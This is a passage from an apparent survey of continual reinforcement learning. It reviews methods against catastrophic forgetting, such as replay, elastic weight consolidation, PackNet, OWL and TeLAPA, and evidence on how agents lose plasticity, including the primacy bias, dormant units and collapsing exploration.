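The researchers also trained the agents with the tasks interleaved, choosing one of the four at random for each episode. With the same total amount of training, all three agents did about as well on each task as agents that trained on that task alone. The networks were therefore large enough to hold all four policies, and the forgetting came from the order of training, as it had in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments in 1989.

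An agent that learns its tasks one at a time can't interleave them, so it has to keep something from the old tasks, such as their data, the weights that mattered for them, or complete copies of the old policies.

### Replaying old data

An agent can protect old tasks by mixing new experience with old experience from its replay buffer in each training batch. The old examples counteract updates for the new task that would damage performance on the old ones.

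When the buffer is full, the agent must discard some experience. Overwriting the oldest data is simple but eventually removes the early tasks completely. Reservoir sampling gives each piece of experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers, so the buffer always holds a uniform sample of everything the agent has seen. In the parking experiment, SAC's buffer ended with 500,000 transitions from each of the last two tasks and none from the first two. A reservoir of a million transitions would have ended with about 250,000 from each of the four tasks.

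Off-policy agents such as SAC can train directly on old transitions. On-policy agents can't, because they estimate how to improve the current policy by averaging over the actions it takes, and old data contain actions in the proportions an older policy chose. The standard correction multiplies each example by $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy turned right 20% of the time and the current one does so 90% of the time, each stored right turn gets a weight of 4.5. Over ten consecutive right turns, the weights multiply to about 3.4 million, so a few rare sequences dominate the estimate. Nolle and colleagues therefore considered replay unsuitable for PPO.

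Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, found a way to combine replay with on-policy learning. Their method, CLEAR, normally uses equal amounts of new and stored experience. For each step it stores the observation, action and reward, along with the action probabilities and value estimate that the network produced at the time. It caps the correction weights so that they can't become extremely large. On stored data it also adds two penalties, which keep the network's outputs close to what they used to be:

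$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \left(V(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)\right)^2$$

The policy penalty is large when the current policy rarely takes an action that the old one often took. The penalty also keeps the two policies similar, which should make the correction weights vary less.

Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks from DMLab, a set of simulated environments, cycling through them repeatedly. The scores below are average rewards over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the agent learned and how much it forgot.

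| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with stored data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR removed nearly all of the forgetting, and most of the benefit came from replay itself. Training on stored data alone also prevented forgetting but slowed new learning. In a test that introduced a fourth task at different points in the sequence, standard CLEAR learned it equally well each time. An agent trained only on stored data did worse the later the task appeared, because the new task made up a smaller share of a fuller buffer.

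Replay can need a lot of memory. A greyscale Atari image of 84 by 84 pixels takes about 7 kilobytes uncompressed, so a million of them take about 7 gigabytes. But an agent may not need to keep much of its experience. In a run of 900 million frames, CLEAR performed almost as well with a buffer of 5 million as with one of 450 million, although it forgot slightly more. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the network may overfit a small buffer because it trains on the same examples so often.

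Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the memory further by separating learning from remembering. A fast learner trains on the current task. When the task ends, a second network, the meta learner, trains to reproduce the actions that the fast learners took in each task. The agent stores only states and actions from the last part of each task, around 1% or 2% of the training data. Forgetting between two tasks is defined as

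$$\mathrm{CF}(\pi_{k-1}, \pi_k) = \sum_s \mu_{k-1}(s)\, d\left(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s), \pi_{k-1}(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

where $\mu_{k-1}(s)$ is how often the old policy visited state $s$ in the old task, and $d$ measures the difference between the two policies there. Weighting by the new policy's visits instead could miss the damage, since the new policy may no longer go to the states that mattered. Sun and colleagues prefer to compare policies because action values can have very different scales, and a task with large rewards would dominate the average.

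Some methods avoid storing real data. In pseudo-rehearsal, the agent generates artificial inputs, which can be random noise, records the network's current outputs for them, and trains on those pairs together with each new example. Marochko, Johard and Mazzara (2017), in *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation*, tried this with Q-learning on a pole-balancing task and concluded that it helps with the right settings.

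Their results are weaker than that suggests. Many of the comparisons used a single run, and with some settings the agent dropped the pole sooner than one acting at random. In averages of ten runs on the version where the agent sees the full state, ordinary Q-learning balanced the pole for about 1,561 steps, compared with 859 for the best pseudo-rehearsal setting. On a version that hides the speeds and accelerations, pseudo-rehearsal did better, with 1,084 steps at best, compared with 617 and 880 for two sets of runs without it.

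A trained generative model can produce examples that are more realistic than noise, but the model must itself learn the old data. Nolle and colleagues note that such models seem to work only for a small number of tasks because their capacity runs out.

### Protecting the weights that mattered

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old data while the agent learns a new task. It discourages changes to the weights that were important for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it with this loss for learning task B after task A:

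$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A. $F_i$ measures the weight's importance, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

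The importance $F_i$ of a weight is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. This entry is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's output with respect to that weight, so it is high when a small change in the weight would alter the outputs a lot. The penalty has a Bayesian justification, in which the probability distribution over the weights after task A becomes the starting point for task B. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower for more important weights.

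Suppose task B would pull two weights from 0 to 1, each with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$. With the penalty, each weight settles at $1/(1 + \lambda F_i)$. If $\lambda = 1$, a weight with importance 10 moves only to 0.09, while one with importance 0.1 moves to 0.91. If the penalty gave every weight the same importance, it could protect task A only by also blocking changes that task B needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A uniform penalty preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly, whereas EWC let the network learn the second task while retaining the first.

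They then trained DQN agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They capped the score for each game at 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, agents never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their total stayed below 1. With EWC they learned several, but still scored lower than ten separate networks, one per game. The agents also had a separate replay buffer and some separate weights for each game, so EWC was not their only way of keeping the games apart.

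One reason for the shortfall may be that EWC incorrectly estimates which weights matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, then added noise to its weights, making only changes that the Fisher information indicated would have no effect. The agent's score still fell as much as it did with noise spread in the way EWC allows. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

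In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC experiments on similar digit tasks and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks slightly harder to learn. EWC helped much less in the parking study. PPO's backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks, improved from −0.904 without EWC to −0.764 with the best of the five settings tested, which is still an average loss of about 76 percentage points of success.

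Increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting, and it halved forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty made new tasks harder to learn. However, they measure forward transfer as the agent's performance on a task before training on it, which doesn't directly show how fast the agent learns the task afterwards.

The parking study used an online version of EWC, which combines the importance values from all past tasks into one running total and lets old contributions fade. The original version stores weights and importance values for each task, so it needs more memory with every task. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, the online version had higher forward transfer than the original at every difficulty level. As the tasks became harder, the online version forgot more and the original forgot less.

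### What protection costs new learning

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, measured the cost to new learning more directly. In their main test, a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a tap, and then goes through the same ten again, with a million steps for each. The agents used SAC with a separate output layer, or head, for every task. Forward transfer compares an agent's learning curve with that of a fresh agent:

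$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{fresh}}_i}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{fresh}}_i}$$

AUC, the area under the learning curve, is the average success rate during training on task $i$. If a fresh agent averages 0.6 and an experienced one 0.4, forward transfer is −0.5.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
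| Same penalty on every weight | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Both penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but the agents then learned new tasks more slowly than fresh agents did. A penalty that is still active can slow learning even if the weights could otherwise adapt well, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the network was damaged.

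EWC prevented far more forgetting here than in the parking study. The separate heads may be part of the reason, since training on a new task could not change the output layers of earlier ones. Wołczyk and colleagues also applied the penalty only to SAC's policy network, the actor, and left its value network, the critic, free to adapt. The critic is needed only for training on the current task, so its forgetting does no immediate harm, but it must relearn a returning task from scratch.

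PackNet divides one network among the tasks. After each task, it removes the least useful weights, retrains and freezes the rest, and makes the removed weights available for the next task. It took only 15% more time than unprotected training and used 50% more parameters. However, it requires the number of tasks in advance, so that it can give each a share of the network, and it also requires the identity of the current task.

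Replay's poor result contrasts with CLEAR's success. Replay's low forgetting score mostly reflects the floor effect, because the agents learned so little. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the critic is the problem, since it has to fit both old and new tasks when they share a buffer. The small share of new data is probably another factor. If the agent samples uniformly from a buffer that keeps everything, the twentieth task makes up only 5% of the data even at the end of its training. CLEAR had the same weakness when it used only stored data, and avoided it by reserving part of every batch for new experience.

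Forgetting can also slow later learning. Wołczyk and colleagues chose sequences of three tasks in which the first task prepared an agent well for the third, but the second did not. Learning the second task reduced how much the first helped with the third, even in agents protected against forgetting.

Agents should have learned faster when the tasks repeated, but forward transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08 without protection and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet. Loss of plasticity is one possible explanation. Another is that each switch emptied the replay buffer, and SAC started collecting new data with random actions. Even training on the same task twice in a row sometimes brought little transfer, but keeping the buffer or exploring with the existing policy improved it.

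Continual World scores from different years are not always comparable, because the original tasks had faulty reward functions and later studies, such as *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), used a corrected version. The benchmark's twenty-task sequence is also short for an agent meant to keep learning indefinitely. In *MEAL*, performance gradually declined as the sequence grew to 100 tasks.

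### When the same state calls for different actions

Replay and weight penalties rely on one set of weights being able to perform every task. Interleaved training showed that this was possible for the parking tasks, but some tasks conflict. Suppose moving left is worth 10 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, moving right is worth the reverse, and the state looks the same in both. A network that trains equally on the two tasks and has no input identifying the current task will learn the average, 5, for both actions, no matter how large it is or how much data it trains on.

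*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a pendulum. One task rewarded the agent for holding it at +90° and the other for holding it at −90°. An agent with a shared replay buffer learned to hold it at 0°, a compromise that is wrong for both. The paper calls this conflict "interference" and distinguishes it from forgetting, because it would occur even if the agent trained on both tasks at once.

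A network can solve conflicting tasks only if it has information about which task it is performing. The agent can take a task label as an input or keep a separate head, network or stored policy for each task. OWL, a method from Kessler and colleagues, uses a separate head for each task on top of shared layers, protects the shared layers with EWC, and empties its replay buffer when the task changes.

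During training, OWL is told when the task changes, but at test time it must choose which head to use. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means finding the best of several options by trying them. It increasingly favours the heads whose predictions match the rewards it receives. The researchers tested OWL on five small mazes, where the agent sees only its surroundings and the start of one maze can look just like the start of another.

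| Agent | Success on five mazes |
|---|---|
| One head, shared replay buffer | 0.01 |
| OWL, choosing its own head | 0.59 |
| OWL, told which task it is in | 0.85 |
| OWL without EWC, told which task it is in | 0.45 |
| Separate head and replay buffer for every task | 0.99 |

The last row shows that replay worked almost perfectly once each task had its own head, so replay itself wasn't the problem, though it required a buffer for every task. Separate heads alone did not prevent forgetting. Without EWC, later training changed the shared layers that the old heads used, and success fell from 0.85 to 0.45.

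Choosing the head is another weak point. The selection method may wrongly favour a head trained on a task with few rewards, because such a head tends to make small prediction errors. Picking a head at random at every step also worked fairly well in the mazes, and the bandit did only modestly better ($p = 0.06$).

### Storing several policies for each task

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to save a copy of the policy after each task. Later training can't degrade the copy, but storage grows with the number of tasks. A saved policy may also be a poor starting point for learning something new, so *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* proposes TeLAPA, a method that keeps many policies for each task.

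TeLAPA first trains a policy with PPO. It then makes copies with randomly changed weights, tests them on the task, and keeps those that perform well but behave differently from one another, aiming for 256 policies per task. When a new task arrives, the method picks a varied set of candidates from all the archives, trains each briefly on the new task, and continues from the most promising one. To compare behaviours, it uses another network that turns recorded episodes into vectors. That network can drift as it learns, so TeLAPA regularly recalculates the vectors for the stored policies.

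The study compared methods across 20 runs on a series of maze tasks that later returned. The time to recover is the number of training steps an agent needed to reach a set standard on a returning task.

| Method | Average success | Time to recover | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | 3.35 million steps | −0.303 |
| No protection | 0.588 | 6.55 million steps | −0.262 |
| One stored policy per task | 0.525 | 5.49 million steps | −0.054 |
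| EWC | 0.487 | 5.58 million steps | −0.014 |

TeLAPA learned more tasks and on average regained them sooner, although recovery times varied widely between runs and their confidence intervals overlapped. It did not reduce forgetting, and its backward transfer was slightly worse than that of an agent with no protection. EWC had almost no forgetting and a lower success rate, partly because it reached the required standard on only 41% of tasks during initial training, compared with 50% for TeLAPA.

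Some direct evidence supports keeping more than one policy. In 35.5% of the pairs of old and new tasks, another competent policy in the archive did better on the new task than the policy that had been best on the old one. Training with the archive took 1.3 times as long as unprotected training, and memory use peaked at about 53 gigabytes. TeLAPA is therefore mainly useful for agents that can take time to relearn an old task when it comes back. An agent that must perform the task immediately would do better with a single saved policy.

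### Does task similarity matter?

PPO forgot nearly everything even though the parking tasks differed only in an angle. The tasks were less similar than they looked, though, because parallel parking needs more manoeuvring and the reward function suited it badly. The reward favoured one direction of travel, so a car facing the wrong way had to turn 180° even though it could have parked facing either way. PPO mastered parallel parking only after Nolle and colleagues changed both the reward and the training settings.

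It therefore helps to distinguish how similar two tasks look from how similar their solutions are. Sun and colleagues define the distance between tasks as the difference between their optimal policies or optimal action values. By that definition, the two pendulum tasks are far apart even though their states look the same. But the definition is hard to apply in advance because it requires the solution to the new task.

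Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined how task similarity affects weight sharing by comparing which weights were important for different digit tasks. When two tasks differed by the shuffling of only a few pixels, the network relied on much the same weights for both in every layer. When most of the image was shuffled, the early layers used different weights for each task, while the layers near the output still shared them. A network trained with EWC can therefore reuse weights where tasks have something in common.

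Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in 2026, studied how task similarity relates to forgetting in reinforcement learning. The agent used tabular Q-learning to navigate a network of connected points. It trained on one map for 2,500 episodes, then on an altered map for another 2,500, and then returned to the original. Over 100 trials at each of three map sizes, Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting.

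On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for very similar and very different maps. However, few maps fell at those extremes, and the results varied greatly. Forgetting was measured as the absolute change in the number of steps to the goal, so improvements also counted as forgetting.

The thesis also doesn't establish what happens in deep networks. A tabular agent forgets because the altered map requires different values for the same table entries, similar to the conflict in the pendulum tasks. A deep network can also forget when its tasks share no states. Graham cites supervised experiments with neural networks in which forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar, the opposite of the pattern on the smaller maps.

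## Evidence that agents become worse at learning

The second pass through the Continual World tasks gave only ambiguous evidence that agents lose plasticity. Other experiments have tested for the loss more directly.

### Returning to the same Atari games

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a Rainbow agent on a repeating sequence of five or ten Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and kept its weights and replay buffer when it moved to the next. In the five-game sequence, it returned to each game after 80 million frames of the other four. Its buffer held only a million frames, so by then it contained no data from the previous visit.

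The agent learned fairly well the first time it played a game. On later visits to most games, it learned more slowly and usually finished with a worse policy. In some games, it eventually stopped improving.

Over time, Rainbow's performance fell below that of an agent that starts from scratch at every switch, with new weights, an empty buffer and a new optimiser state. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because the agent that starts from scratch keeps nothing it learned before the switch.

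However, instead of running the reset agent, Abbas and colleagues took a fresh Rainbow agent's learning curve from its first visit to each game and repeated it for all later visits. On average this should make little difference, since every restart would repeat the same experiment. But the results are averages of only five runs, so if a game's first visits happened to go well, the baseline is too high for every later visit.

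Abbas and colleagues did few runs because some of the experiments took 50 days. They call the results "demonstrative" and say that they can't establish that such failures will always occur. The evidence is stronger because the decline appeared under several conditions. DQN agents also declined, as did Rainbow agents that spent 50 million frames on each visit. The decline was less pronounced with 10 million frames per visit.

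The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Rainbow started each visit with a replay buffer full of frames from the previous game, and probably with that game's optimiser statistics. The agent replaces the old frames early in a visit, so they could delay its learning but are unlikely to explain a low score 20 million frames later.

Rainbow also showed no sign of remembering a game when that game came back, so forgetting and loss of plasticity occurred together. Even with CReLU, an activation function that kept the agent learning about as well as a new one, Rainbow had to relearn every game. In most games, it therefore fell further and further behind an agent that played one game without interruption.

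### Inside the network during ten visits to Alien

To see why Rainbow was learning so little, Abbas and colleagues examined its network during each visit to the game Alien. They compared it with an agent that had played the same number of Alien frames and nothing else.

On the tenth visit, the switching agent's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% for the uninterrupted agent. The switching agent's loss had grown large, so its weights were not changing less simply because the network already fit its data, which would be harmless. The uninterrupted agent's loss had fallen.

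A large loss would normally produce large gradients, but the switching agent's gradients had shrunk almost to zero, apparently because of its activation function. Rainbow uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. When a unit outputs zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so the network can't adjust them no matter how wrong its prediction is.

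Rainbow's convolutional layers feed two hidden layers of 512 units each. One helps estimate the value of the state and the other the relative merit of each action. By the late visits, fewer than 1% of the units in these hidden layers, or about five per layer, had nonzero outputs. The convolutional layers stayed active, but they too could learn little because gradients reach them only through the hidden layers.

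The agent was making large errors on the data it had and barely changing its weights in response, so the problem probably wasn't just that it had reached harder parts of the game or was collecting worse data. These measurements come from a single game, though, and they don't show whether the inactive units caused the poor learning or resulted from an earlier problem.

### The primacy bias

An agent can also become worse at learning within a single task. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which damages later learning. The bias is named after the human tendency to give too much weight to first impressions.

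One experiment tested the effect of extreme early training on SAC, using a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. SAC normally makes one update per step. Here, the agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained as usual. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but SAC also performed poorly on this task in a realistic setting, with nine updates per step from the start. To check whether that agent failed only because its bad policy had collected bad data, Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings. The fresh agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data was good enough to learn from.

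This is some of the best evidence for loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning, because it comes close to comparing old and new networks on the same data, though the fresh agent went on to collect its own. The researchers saw something similar in an agent that learns from images. It made no progress on a task with rare rewards, even though about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal.

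Replay gives early experience extra influence. Suppose a buffer keeps everything, and the agent makes $R$ updates per step, each on $B$ transitions drawn uniformly. By step $T$, it has drawn a transition stored at step $t$ about

$$R\,B\,\ln\left(\frac{T}{t}\right)$$

times. After a million steps, it has therefore used a transition from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000. Raising the replay ratio doesn't change this proportion, but it does increase the number of updates the agent makes while its buffer is still small.

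Nikishin and colleagues found that resets, which replace some or all of the weights with newly initialized ones, helped more at higher replay ratios, meaning more updates per environment step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. But some tasks seemed unaffected by high replay ratios. On cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the agent succeeded consistently even at 32 updates per step, and resets did not help much.

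However, overfitting may be the wrong explanation. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a simpler task, spinning an object with a finger. The agents collected 1,000 transitions and then made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates on them. They could still learn afterwards, but agents that had made more of these updates took longer to start improving.

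Their value estimates had grown enormously during early training, even for states and actions in the buffer. An overfitted network would have predicted those values correctly and made its mistakes elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues think the growth starts when the policy chooses actions missing from the buffer and the network overestimates their values. This resembles the feedback that Achiam and colleagues described, but here the Adam optimiser's momentum may amplify it.

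They tested part of this explanation by keeping the policy close to the actions in the buffer. The estimates then grew much less but did not stop growing. In ordinary training on a humanoid robot with 32 updates per step, the estimates diverged at arbitrary times, so the problem was not limited to the agent's first experiences.

This changes what we can conclude about plasticity from the original experiment. A network that first has to correct absurdly high values will do worse than a fresh network if training time is limited, but it may learn normally afterwards. Some of the agents had a more lasting problem, because their estimates fell from very high to very low and their features collapsed into few dimensions. Some of these agents recovered and others did not, which might explain why the agents of Nikishin and colleagues never recovered. According to Klein and colleagues, more recent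 research has moved away from explanations based on early overfitting and towards ones based on measurable changes inside the network.

### A simulated ant on changing ground

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found a severe decline in PPO agents, even though PPO discards its data after a few passes and so can't build up old experience in a buffer. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, to move forwards as fast and efficiently as possible. Every 2 million steps, they drew a new value between 0.02 and 2.00 for the friction between its feet and the floor, so the ant had to adapt how it walked.

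PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Versions that kept their plasticity lost some performance at each change but regained it as they adapted. These results are averages of 100 runs, so they are much less likely to be due to luck than the Atari results. Part of the problem was the default setting of the Adam optimiser, which lets a sudden large gradient cause a very large update. Changing that setting slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

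Dohare and colleagues then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Over 30 runs, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, or almost always inactive. Performance also fell sharply on two other walking robots. Researchers usually stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention.

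The floor never changed, so the collapse must have come from the agent's own learning. It involved both kinds of failure, since the agent forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't learn one again.

The changing-friction test has become a common benchmark. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) uses a longer version for both the ant and a humanoid robot, with 400 million steps and a change in friction every 20 million.

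But a falling reward is only indirect evidence of lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) explains that researchers use performance as a substitute because they haven't identified the cause of the loss. In reinforcement learning, an agent's performance also depends on the data it collects. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say evidence from reinforcement learning can't be as definitive as evidence from supervised learning.

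The problem was serious for the ant. PPO samples each of the ant's movements from a bell curve. The network sets the centre $\mu$, and a separate learned parameter sets the width $\sigma$, which determines how much the agent varies its actions. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 runs and recorded $\sigma$. When rewards collapsed, $\sigma$ had collapsed too, and the methods that prevented the decline also kept $\sigma$ larger.

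A small $\sigma$ reduces exploration, and it also makes the policy harder to train. For a single action $a$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

A typical action lies about $\sigma$ away from the centre, so the gradient is roughly $1/\sigma$ in size. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.01, typical gradients become 100 times larger. Grieco and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the curvature of the loss grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, which is a factor of 10,000 in this example. A learning rate that used to be safe can then make training unstable.

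To test whether $\sigma$ mattered, they stopped PPO from learning it and instead used the values recorded in a run with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that had prevented the collapse. With these values, PPO without the penalty did about as well as PPO with it. In another test, they let $\sigma$ fall as usual but reduced the learning rate along with it. The agent no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Smaller updates evidently weren't enough to let the agent adapt to new floors.

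They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints and continued training. Resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value, without resetting the rest of the network, helped the arm adapt much faster. A real arm also reached its targets more accurately with the adapted policies, though the researchers tested only one trained policy per method.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ can fully explain why the remedies worked on the ant. That seems too strong, because they tested a single schedule for $\sigma$, copied from an agent that was already learning well. Still, anyone using the ant as evidence of damage to a network's weights now has to show that the agent hadn't simply stopped exploring. The explanation doesn't apply directly to the Atari games, where Rainbow chooses among a fixed set of actions and has no $\sigma$.

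### Similar tasks and gradual changes

Replacing one Atari game with another changes the images, the rules and the scale of the rewards at once. Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder change, switching between modes of the same game.

| Game | Modes in the sequence | What happened on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10 | Performance fell, most sharply in a few modes |
| Freeway | 8 | The agent recovered faster and did better than before |
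| Space Invaders | 10 | Performance held up in all but one mode |

Repeated switching therefore doesn't always cause a loss. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to return a ball, and most of the worst-affected modes let the player steer the ball or catch it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that larger changes in the rules do more damage, but note that it is hard to judge beforehand how similar two tasks will be for an agent. With only three games, the effect of similarity is also hard to separate from the effects of other differences, such as the difficulty of the modes.

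How suddenly a task changes may matter as well as how much it changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) studied this in supervised learning. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

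They then faded out the old labels while fading in the new ones. With a transition of 50 small steps, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy throughout. A transition with a single halfway stage helped, but much less. Halfway through each transition, the network trained on labels that gave every digit equal probability, so part of the benefit could have come from erasing its confident old answers. But smaller steps also helped in a text task, where they made the transition by mixing examples from the old and new tasks, without this halfway stage.

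Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a little, so training can follow them. After an abrupt change, the old weights may be a poor starting point. They proved a version of this for gradient descent that starts near a minimum, assuming each change only slightly distorts the shape of the loss around that minimum. These conditions may not hold for an agent whose targets depend on its own estimates.

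Networks can lose plasticity even when change is gradual. Dohare and colleagues trained small networks on a prediction problem in which one bit of the input flipped at regular intervals, and the networks lost plasticity with all six activation functions tested. They had only five hidden units, too few to represent the function they were learning, so they had to keep readjusting as the inputs changed. A larger network might have done better. The ant's performance also collapsed under constant friction, without any sudden change in its environment.

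Reinforcement learning lacks the same comparison between abrupt and gradual versions of one task, though suitable environments exist. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), for example, uses a maze where the chance of slipping drifts over time, and walking robots whose body mass shifts every ten episodes.

### Noisy environments

Most simulated tasks lack the noise of real sensors and motors. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) adds random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents in three simulated robot tasks. An agent influenced too much by early experience may learn from the noise in its first samples instead of averaging it out.

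They measured plasticity directly instead of inferring it from rewards. At intervals during training, they took the agent's value network and gave it new targets, which were its current outputs plus random offsets. They then trained it on these targets for a fixed number of steps. If $L(\theta)$ is the error before this training and $L(\theta_T)$ the error after $T$ steps, the plasticity score is

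$$\mathcal{P}(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta) - L(\theta_T)}{L(\theta)}$$

A score of 0.9 means the network removed 90% of the error. Scores from different stages of training are comparable because the targets always start at about the same distance from the network's outputs.

On quadruped-run, noisier observations led to lower plasticity, and most agents that did no better than random had lost nearly all of their plasticity. The pattern was weaker on humanoid-walk. Many agents failed there with only a mild loss of plasticity, and some failed without any noise, so something else must also make that task hard.

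On walker-run, the easiest of the three tasks, noise instead left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise stops agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. Agents with higher plasticity scored slightly worse on this task. A network can therefore lose some of its ability to fit new targets without performing worse on the task it is learning.

The link between plasticity and reward on the harder tasks is a correlation. It pools agents trained with and without methods for preserving plasticity, and those methods can improve rewards in other ways. Each setting had five runs. Bordne and Biedenkapp believe that noise and loss of plasticity reinforce each other. This fits the results, but failing for another reason might also cause an agent to lose plasticity.

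Plasticity fell most in the very early stages of training, and noise made the drop larger. That timing fits the primacy bias. However, if agents were overfitting their first noisy samples, those with higher replay ratios should have been more sensitive to noise, and they generally were not.

In the noisiest version of quadruped-run, the value estimates of ordinary SAC agents diverged and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider this instability the main cause of failure there, and more damaging than a gradual loss of plasticity. They found no comparable divergence on humanoid-walk. Value divergence can itself cause a severe loss of plasticity, so a low final score isn't enough to tell which problem came first.

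## What changes inside a network that stops learning

Researchers measure the network as well as the agent's score, because the score can't show why the network has stopped learning. They count inactive units, check how differently the network represents different states, and track the size of its weights and the structure of its gradients. Many of these measurements change together as plasticity declines.

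### Dead and dormant units

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation $z$, and passes it through an activation function. A ReLU outputs $h = \max(0, z)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $L$ for an incoming weight $w_j$, which multiplies the input $x_j$, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0)\cdot x_j$$

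The middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is negative for every input in the training data, neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights change. The outgoing weights stay fixed because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output, which is zero. Researchers call such a unit dead. It can recover only if earlier layers change enough to make $z$ positive again.

Many units are nearly inactive without being completely dead. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score that compares each unit's average activation with the average for its layer:

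$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

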